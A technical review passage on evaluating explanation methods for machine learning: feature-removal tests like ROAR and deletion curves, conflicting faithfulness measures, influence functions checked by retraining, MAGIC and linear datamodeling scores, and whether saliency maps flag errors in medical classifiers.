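ROAR scores a random rectangle as a far better explanation than random pixels, although neither explains anything. This is because a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but in a large gap the neighbours are missing too.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps before running the test. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Z stands for the network and the attribution method, A for the original map, Ã for the blurred map and X for the image, then

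I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring a map uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network. If blurring still improves the ROAR score, a better score does not show that a map contains more information about the network.

They prove that this can happen with an example in which two pixels, X₁ and X₂, are independent coin flips and the label equals X₁. The original map marks one of the two pixels, depending on Z, and ROAR sets the marked pixel to 0. A retrained classifier can be right 75 percent of the time, since X₁ survives in half the images. If the map is processed so that it always marks X₁, the best possible accuracy falls to 50 percent. This counts as a perfect result, but the map is now the same for every Z, so it contains no information about Z.

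On three image datasets, two simple ways of smoothing a map lowered accuracy under ROAR, one in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. Under ROAD, which hides the mask, the effect remained, with counts of 76 and 78 out of 81. Before any smoothing, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Blurring can improve a map without violating the inequality, because averaging neighbouring scores can cancel noise and bring the ranking closer to the truth, even though it discards information. The random rectangles are therefore stronger evidence against ROAR than the blurred maps, since a rectangle placed at random cannot be closer to the truth about the network. The rectangles also make the 2018 result for squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad hard to interpret, because both methods may have scored better by removing compact areas.

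### The effect of the replacement value

Tests without retraining depend heavily on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion and insertion tests on 14,000 explanations of one ImageNet network with 11 baselines, including constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion test's ranking of attribution methods changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a baseline that suits it.

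The same problem occurs in a linear model. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, and consider the input (0.2, 0.9), where f = 1.5. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Gradient times input is (0.6, 0.9), which ranks x₂ first.

| Replacement | Gradient order | Gradient-times-input order |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.9, then 0 | 0.6, then 0 |
| Lower the feature by 0.1 | 1.2, then 1.1 | 1.4, then 1.1 |

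Gradient times input has the lower curve in the first row, and the gradient has the lower curve in the second. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models, a baseline of zero favours gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, while random noise favours methods that rank features by the gradient. The second part holds only if the noise lowers the features on average. The noise in their proof lies between 0 and 1, which raises the score of a feature with a positive weight, so the best order would be the reverse.

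Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts from a picture made entirely of baseline values, and Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of the methods' insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data. They judged this by how far the network's internal activity for each picture was from its activity for the nearest familiar image. An insertion score may therefore mainly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar pictures. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the pictures were more familiar.

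None of the standard baselines both removed information well and kept the pictures familiar. Even a picture made only of baseline values often led the network to predict some class with confidence. Realistic filling can leave evidence in the picture. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the filling program will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues searched for an artificial image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and used it as the baseline. This gave a better compromise than the standard baselines, but each network needs its own image.

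A medical study from September 2026 tested the effect of the replacement on breast scans. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer to sort MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and evaluated seven saliency methods. They replaced patches of each scan with black, with white or with the scan's darkest value. They also used attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch altogether instead of showing it a new value. The average heights of the deletion curves were:

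| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights a transformer uses to mix information between patches, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. When Poolpol and colleagues replaced patches with black, the methods were barely distinguishable from random deletion. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, and confidence fell quickly whichever patches were removed. With attention masking, all three methods did clearly better than random.

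The order of the two best methods also changed with the replacement, but the differences between them were within the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that a poor replacement can hide the difference between an informative map and a random one. The classifier was only 57 percent accurate. That does not invalidate the test, because a map can faithfully describe a poor model, but the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate classifier.

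Poolpol and colleagues also show that a map's deletion score depends on whether the map explains one class or all of them. Some attention-based methods give the same map for every class. To compare other methods with these, the researchers averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three classes and used absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random result. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore come from targeting a single class.

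### Three definitions of faithfulness

Two tests can disagree even with a perfect way of removing features, because they measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures. Let s be the model's score for the class it predicted, φ a list of influence scores, and R a small set of features offered as the reason for the decision.

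- **Infidelity** is the average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes I. The influence scores should predict how far the output falls under each change, so lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(only R kept). The features in R should be enough to support the decision, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(R removed). The decision should depend on the features in R, so higher is better.

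Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its score if a scan shows mark 1, mark 2 or both, and adds 0.4 if it shows mark 3. The scan being explained has all three marks, so its score is s = 1. The influence scores for marks 1, 2 and 3 are (0.6, 0, 0.4) in explanation A and (0, 0, 0.4) in explanation B. If we keep only the top feature from each explanation, we keep mark 1 from A and mark 3 from B.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
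|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| Infidelity, removing one mark at a time | 0.12 | 0 | B |
| Infidelity, removing all marks together | 0 | 0.36 | A |

Mark 1 supports more of the score than mark 3 does, but removing mark 1 has no effect because mark 2 takes its place. Either explanation can score better on infidelity, depending on the changes used to calculate it. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features and three explanations in which each measure ranks a different explanation first.

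A ranking does well on deletion, as on comprehensiveness, if removing its top features lowers the model's score. It does well on insertion, as on sufficiency, if those features are enough to restore the score. The two tests can therefore give different results when features are redundant.

### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures disagree because the idea of faithfulness is incomplete. Their argument has three steps:

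1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate.
2. A heatmap or a list of features does not make one definite claim. It could mean that the decision depends on those features, that they are enough to produce it, or that the output will change by certain amounts if they change.
3. The general requirement to be faithful therefore cannot determine which measure is right. The purpose of the explanation has to settle what it claims.

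To support this, they rewrite eight existing measures in a common form that requires three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. Once someone has made these choices, whether an explanation is faithful has a definite answer. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

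The argument explains the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness well, but it applies less clearly to black patches and attention masking in the breast scans. Both methods are meant to measure the effect of losing a patch, and black patches seem to do it badly, which looks like a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this by saying that the choice of replacement can be either kind of problem, depending on the setting.

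Their main example is the legal requirement that lenders in the United States tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. These reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, divides the difference in score among the factors, and names those with the largest shares.

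Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, so the first two factors get 2 each. A notice listing the two factors with the largest values would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

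The measures above disagree about this notice too. The next table assumes that a factor has no effect once it takes its value from the reference profile:

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected | Log-odds added by these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit use and late payments | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit use and short history | 4 | 4 | 4 |

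The comprehensiveness test supports choosing credit use and late payments, while the sufficiency test supports the Shapley ranking. Shanklin and colleagues think the applicant's ability to find errors and improve the application counts against the Shapley ranking, but not decisively. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would be selected by a rule based on single corrections.

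The answer is clearer for the reference profile. A notice has to explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and one of the official examples compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. This supports a reference profile close to the threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows that choice, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

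### Large comparisons of metrics

Researchers often report one or two faithfulness metrics, or the average of several. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined how much this choice affects the result. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset. The metrics cover faithfulness, stability under small changes, and the simplicity of the map.

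Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, they did so in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two related methods, but in only about 27 percent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and one variant of Grad-CAM. The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the network or the dataset. Studies that test one of these four methods with a single metric could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the metric they use.

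Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately under each metric, then reporting the average rank and how much the ranks vary. This reveals disagreement between the metrics, but metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, all three simplicity metrics scored Grad-CAM's smooth patches as more complex than scattered pixels, because they treat each pixel separately, regardless of its position.

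LATEC also contradicts part of the 2018 ROAR result, since Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad. They did not retrain the models, however, so the two studies measured different things. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, did best overall in LATEC.

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found a similar benefit from averaging. They examined versions of integrated gradients that use large image generators to find a curved path from baseline to image. Replacing the generator with a baseline of random noise and a straight path gave equal or better deletion and insertion scores. Averaging over several such baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics.

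Kavak and Wachinger also criticise DiffIG, a method that chooses its paths with the help of a model trained to predict DiffIG's score on a combined insertion and deletion test. A high score on that test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the guidance may favour paths that exploit the test's choice of baseline or the network's response to strange pictures. In DiffIG's experiments, the method still reached 96 to 99 percent of the best score without this guidance.

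## Influence of training examples, checked by retraining

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's output after retraining without that example. Retraining therefore gives the right answer by definition, whereas in ROAR it is a weakness. A training set with one example fewer is still an ordinary training set, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement, as they do when they remove a pixel. But measuring the effect of each of a million examples takes a million further training runs, so researchers estimate the effects and retrain only to check some of the estimates.

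### A model that predicts the mean

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every input. If it learns from the values 2, 4 and 9 by minimising squared error, θ is their mean, 5. Retraining without the 9 gives 3, so the leave-one-out effect of the 9 is −2.

The influence function estimates this effect without retraining. It calculates how fast θ changes when an example's weight in the training data falls slightly, then applies that same rate until the weight reaches zero. For this model, the estimated effect of removing a value z is (5 − z)/3, while the true effect is (5 − z)/2.

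| Value removed | Mean of the others | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | −1.33 |

The estimates rank the three values correctly, but each is a third too small, because the rate increases as the weight falls. With n values, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true effect, so with 1,000 values it is only 0.1 percent too small.

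### Deriving the influence function

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the influence function from robust statistics into machine learning in 2017. The derivation below follows Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N training examples. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimise J. Reducing the weight of z by ε changes the minimum to

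θ(ε) = argmin [ J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) ]

Setting ε = 1/N removes z altogether. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*), where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by 1/N gives the estimated parameters after removal:

θ(1/N) ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

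For an output f, such as a class score or the loss on a test input, the estimated change is

(1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

In the example of the mean, let L be (θ − z)²/2. Then H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. Multiplying by 1/3 gives −1.33.

The derivation assumes that J is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum. It also assumes that training has reached that minimum, and that 1/N is a small enough change for a straight-line approximation to be accurate. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and Bae and colleagues found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for such models.

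Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Their loss functions can have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. H is also too large to invert, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Programs therefore approximate H⁻¹∇L and add a damping term λ to the diagonal of H so that an inverse exists.

### What the estimate approximates in a neural network

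Earlier work had found that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a neural network, and had described them as fragile. Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch into five parts and measured each one. Most of it came from these three:

- **Starting point:** a network retrained from its original random weights can end up at a different minimum, while the influence function describes movement around the trained weights.
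- **Damping:** the added λ acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- **Unfinished training:** if training stopped early, training again without an example also changes the network by bringing it closer to a minimum.

The straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of H contributed much less. Bae and colleagues concluded that the influence function is a good estimate of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response. If θₛ are the parameters at the end of training, finished or not, this response is the θ that minimises

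(1/N) Σᵢ D(prediction of θ for xᵢ, prediction of θₛ for xᵢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the old ones. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to the old ones, the second makes the loss on z count for less, and the last keeps the parameters close to θₛ.

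The model of the mean shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stopped early, at θₛ = 4. Continuing without the 9 until training finishes gives 3, a fall of 1. Continuing with the 9 would have given 5, so the fall of 1 is a fall of 2 from losing the 9 plus a rise of 1 from further training. With λ = 0, the proximal Bregman response is 1.5, a fall of 2.5, because it pulls the prediction toward 4 and pushes it away from 9. If training had finished at 5, the response would be 3, the same as retraining.

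To compare these quantities in real networks, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from a set of handwritten digits. The table shows how well the influence function's estimates of the change in test loss correlated with each alternative:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
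| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The match with the proximal Bregman response is weaker when measured by rank correlation, which was only 0.52 for LeNet. But the correlations with retraining are close to what might occur by chance in a sample of 20.

Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that it can replace retraining as the standard for testing influence functions. That is reasonable for someone choosing which labels to check by hand. But a patient may want to know whether a classifier would have given the same diagnosis if the hospital had left a certain scan out of its training data. Answering this requires the leave-one-out effect, which these estimates did not predict.

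### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from a large training set usually changes a network very little, so the effect is hard to measure. Researchers therefore often remove many examples at once and use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For one test input, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the test input.
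3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A method's LDS is the average of these correlations over many test inputs, and a perfect score is 1. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) trained five copies of the language model GPT-2 small on each of 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data, for a total of 500 training runs. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, had the highest LDS at 0.394. A simpler method that compares the gradients of the training and test examples without using the Hessian scored 0.058.

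Rank correlation ignores the size of the predicted changes. In the example of the mean, removing two of the three values changes the prediction by −3, −1 or +4, depending on which value remains. Adding up the influence estimates for the two removed values gives −1, −0.33 and +1.33. Each estimated change is a third of the true change, but the order is correct, so the LDS is 1.

The subsets are also random, but people usually ask about removing a particular group of examples. A hospital might want to know how a classifier would behave if it were trained without any of the scans from one machine. A method can have a high LDS because it is roughly right about thousands of examples, and still be wrong about the few that matter most to one decision.

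### Redundant examples and additive predictions

Adding up fixed scores assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. In October 2026, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues pointed out in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that predictions made this way cannot represent redundant or complementary data. The LDS in its usual form adds up fixed scores to make its predictions, so it assesses only additive predictions.

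Suppose two documents state the same fact, and a model learns the fact if its training data include at least one of them. Removing either document alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the model's score on a question about the fact from 1 to 0. If each document has an influence of 0, their sum wrongly predicts that removing both changes nothing. If each has an influence of 0.5, as the Shapley value would give, their sum correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but the predicted drop from removing just one is 0.5 when the actual drop is 0. No pair of fixed scores correctly predicts the effects of removing the first document, the second, and both. The same problem arises with two input features when either one is enough for a decision.

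Heidari and colleagues measured how much error this assumption causes on a task with strong interactions. They divided the training data into 24 groups. Answering a question required knowing two relations, each taught by three interchangeable groups. They trained transformers on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible combinations of groups, then fitted models to predict the results for other combinations. An additive model had a normalised error of 0.669, while a model that allowed interactions among many groups had an error of 0.071.

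The difference was smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on facts about sport and music, where allowing interactions raised the share of variation explained from 0.579 to 0.668. How much the additive assumption matters therefore depends on how much the training examples overlap or depend on one another.

### One training run or the average of many

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A leave-one-out effect could therefore describe one particular training run or the average over many. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separate the two with a formula for the error of a predicted output:

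expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

The average is over runs on the same altered dataset. Even a perfect prediction of the average doesn't account for the variance between runs, which no change to the data can explain. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variance by fixing the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice. The output then depends only on the data, so a method can in principle predict it exactly.

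The right target depends on the question. An investigator asking why a deployed classifier misclassified a scan needs the effect on that classifier. A developer deciding whether to buy a dataset needs the average effect, because the next training run will use new random choices. Averaging perfect single-run predictions over enough runs would also give the average effect, but knowing the average is not enough to work out the effect on any one run.

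Measuring the average effect of removing one example takes many training runs because the effect is small compared with the variation between runs. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the runs are independent and the variation is normal, comparing one run trained with the example to one trained without it gives the wrong sign 44 percent of the time. Averaging 50 such comparisons reduces this to 16 percent.

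### A check with 2,550 training runs

Li and colleagues measured averaged leave-one-out effects directly. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia articles as training data and chose 50 of them at random before calculating any influence scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and order of examples. When they removed a passage, they left its batch one example short so that the later batches stayed the same.

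They then tested two methods that compress gradients to save storage. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 removals twice, by predicted and by measured effect on the loss. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for their own method, LoRIF, and 0.365 for an earlier one, LoGRA. The confidence intervals did not overlap.

The scores therefore contain information about the effects of single examples, but they are far from accurate. With a correlation of 0.4, the predicted ranks account for only about 16 percent of the variation in the measured ranks. Some noise remains after averaging 50 runs, so even a perfect method might score below 1. The test is small, but it uses randomly chosen examples, so the result does not depend on a few unusually influential passages.

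Removing larger groups gave a clearer result. Li and colleagues used LoRIF to rank the examples in a much larger training set from most to least helpful for ten test passages. Retraining without the top tenth raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, by 7.9. Retraining without the bottom tenth lowered it by 2.7. Both retrained models saw the same number of examples for the same number of steps, so the difference must come from which examples were missing.

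### MAGIC: following the whole training run

The usual influence function uses only the final parameters, but two training runs can end with the same parameters and still depend on the data in different ways. Suppose the model of the mean starts at θ = 0 and takes a single training step:

θ = 0 − (1/3)[(0 − 2) + (0 − 4) + (0 − 9)] = 5

The final value is 5, as before. If we remove the 9 but still divide by three, the same step gives (2 + 4)/3 = 2. The leave-one-out effect for this procedure is therefore −3 rather than −2, but the usual influence function still gives −1.33 because it uses only the final value.

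MAGIC instead differentiates the output through every step of training. It gives each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1, and calculates ∂f/∂wᵢ, the rate at which the final output f changes with that weight. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their rates. In the example, θ = (2w₁ + 4w₂ + 9w₃)/3 after one step, so the rate for the 9 is 3 and the predicted effect of removing it is −3, which is exactly right.

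For a real network, the program works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it reloads the parameters and the batch of examples, and adds up how much each example's weight affected the output through that step. This calculation is exact, unlike the approximations of H⁻¹. The only approximation is to assume that the output changes linearly as an example's weight goes from 1 to 0.

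Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets containing 1 percent of the training data and retraining with all random choices fixed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses well, which rank correlation does not measure.

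Part of this gap may arise because the earlier methods aim to predict an average over training runs, while the test used single runs. MAGIC's correlation fell as the share of removed data rose towards 20 percent, as expected of a linear approximation.

The method needs a separate pass through training for each test input, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Computing the scores for a single prediction on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one processor. Earlier methods took much longer for one prediction, but their running time hardly grows with the number of predictions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the computation needed for large numbers of predictions. One pass can differentiate a weighted sum of many outputs, so the paper estimated the influence scores for each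 output from a small number of such sums.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights must change the rates ∂f/∂wᵢ only slightly. Otherwise, the rate at a weight of 1 doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing an example. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Developers can often modify them to be smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom say that finding a suitable version can take work. A simple alternative is to train normally for a few hundred steps and apply MAGIC only to the rest of the run, but the scores then omit the effect of the data used in those first steps.

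### Searching for the source of a grammatical rule

Predicting the effect of random removals does not show whether the highest-scoring examples are the ones that taught a model a particular behaviour. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on language models of the GPT-2 type, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Their method has three steps:

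1. Find every training sentence that contains a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and set these sentences aside.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences, and check that only the full model has learned the property.
3. Calculate influence scores for the full model and check whether the highest-scoring sentences are among those set aside.

The retraining in step 2 matters because a model may learn a property from other sentences. To test whether a model had learned each of four grammatical properties, Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and checked whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. For words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, the largest model chose correctly in 86 percent of pairs. Removing the relevant sentences reduced this to 54 percent, close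 to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For the word order of certain questions, accuracy fell from 58.7 to 44.5 percent.

Even after the removal, the larger models learned which quantifiers can follow "there are", probably because the filter missed some sentences. Removal also did not stop models from learning most facts. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the training data fell by only 3.2 points for a model trained on Wikipedia and 3.7 points for one trained on Common Corpus, a large collection of openly licensed texts. They therefore continued only with questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not, which left 261 facts for the Wikipedia model and 52 for the Common Corpus model.

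They scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, then looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question. The table compares how many of the top ten contained the property under the best of three influence methods and under BM25, a standard search method that matches words and does not use the model.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property | BM25 |
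|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw, capital of Poland | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital of Poland | up to 26% | lower |

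BM25 finds reflexive pronouns easily because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun. K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical properties. Of the three influence methods, the one that ignores the Hessian did worst.

Many high-scoring sentences without the property contained related evidence, so they are not necessarily mistakes. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to a masculine form. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which Dai and others removed the most influential sentences without the property and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing the same number of random sentences, so at least some of this indirect evidence matters.

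High scores are harder to justify for facts. Using K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which probably ranked highly because the method scales every sentence's gradient to the same length, so a single name counts for more in a short text. Such a fragment states no fact about Argentina, although a model may learn to answer "Buenos Aires" partly because the name is common.

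The study used one training run for each condition and calculated scores for a sample of five million sentences, so the exact percentages could change with another seed or sample. It also required pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, which a user investigating an ordinary output often doesn't have. Without the incorrect sentence, the scores were much less useful for reflexive pronouns and for words that need a negation.

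### Facts repeated in many documents

Invented facts avoid the problem of incomplete filtering, since a model cannot have learned them anywhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented functions that always return the same value, and varied how many documents described each function. They measured recall, the share of a function's N documents that appear among the N highest-scoring documents. As N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another approximation of the influence function. When they added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's recall dropped to 0.

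The scores can have low recall with 50 documents and still be accurate estimates of leave-one-out effects. If 49 other documents contain the same fact, removing one should have almost no effect, so its correct score is close to 0. A user who wants to know where the model learned the fact needs all 50, and a leave-one-out score is the wrong measure for that purpose.

Yu and colleagues also found that, when scoring documents, the methods give too little weight to words the model already predicts well. The usual training loss for a word that the model predicts with probability p is −log p. Its gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of −log(p/(1 − p)). If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the other, and the gradients from the rest of the document outweigh it. Using −log(p/(1 − p)) instead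 and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

### When removing influential examples has little effect

A developer might use influence scores to change a model's behaviour by removing the examples responsible for it or giving them more weight. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues tried this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four language models with between one and seven billion parameters. They targeted the models' behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples with the most positive or most negative influence on this behaviour. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, and retrained the models with the data in the same order.

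The results were unstable and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights did not make them consistent. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and replaced their answers with refusals, the models declined to answer much more often. The same replacement had a smaller effect on randomly selected examples.

The scores had therefore identified examples that were useful for changing the behaviour, but they did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Some of the mismatch may arise because the scores concerned the probability of particular refusals, while the test counted how often the models refused. A developer who deletes examples to remove a behaviour still has to retrain the model to find out whether it worked.

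## Saliency maps as justification for image decisions

A developer can delete training examples and retrain a classifier to see what changes. A doctor who receives a classifier's verdict on a scan usually gets only a heatmap. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, state the assumption behind this practice: a reader will notice when the model looks in the wrong place. That assumption combines three premises:

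1. The map shows which parts of the image the model used.
2. A model that used the wrong part has probably made a wrong decision, and a model that used the right part has probably made a right one.
3. A reader who sees the map notices the difference and acts on it.

Papers that introduce medical classifiers often support these premises with a small set of heatmaps. *TrustNet*, which describes a stroke-detection network, uses six CT images to argue that the heatmaps of false alarms highlight unimportant regions. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95 percent at least partly matched the expected region. But all 100 came from correct decisions, so the review can't show whether the heatmaps of wrong decisions look different. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* compares heatmaps from correct and incorrect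 predictions, and reports that a measure of how spread out they were distinguished the two groups. It also warns that agreement with experts does not show that Grad-CAM reflects how the network decides.

### Maps that change while the decision stays the same

In 2017, Ghorbani and others made edits to photographs that were too small for a person to notice. The edits changed the saliency maps but not the classifier's labels. Two years later, Dombrowski and others used similar edits to make the maps show patterns they chose. They traced the problem to the curvature of the network's output, which allows the gradient to change direction sharply while the output barely changes.

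A unit that outputs the larger of two pixel values, f = max(x₁, x₂), is an extreme case. The gradient is (1, 0) at (0.501, 0.500), so the map marks only the first pixel, and (0, 1) at (0.500, 0.501), so the map marks only the second. The output is 0.501 both times. Each map gives the correct slope at its input, but a reader who takes the marked pixel as the reason for the decision would give opposite reasons for two pictures that look identical.

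Kindermans and others, also in 2017, showed that some maps change when a constant is added to every input, even if the network compensates for it. Suppose one classifier stores black as 0 and white as 1, and computes a class score S = 2x₁ + 3x₂. A second stores black as −1 and white as 0, and computes S = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5, so both give every picture the same score. For a picture whose first pixel is white and second pixel is black, gradient times input gives (2, 0) for the first classifier and (0, −3) for the second. The highlight moves from the first pixel to the second only because the pixel values are stored differently.

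The plain gradient is (2, 3) in both cases. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (2, 0) in both, if the user changes the stored value of black from 0 to −1. So the fault is in the hidden baseline of gradient times input, and a careful user can avoid it. Imperceptible edits are harder to guard against because they exploit the network itself.

### Conflicting maps of the same network

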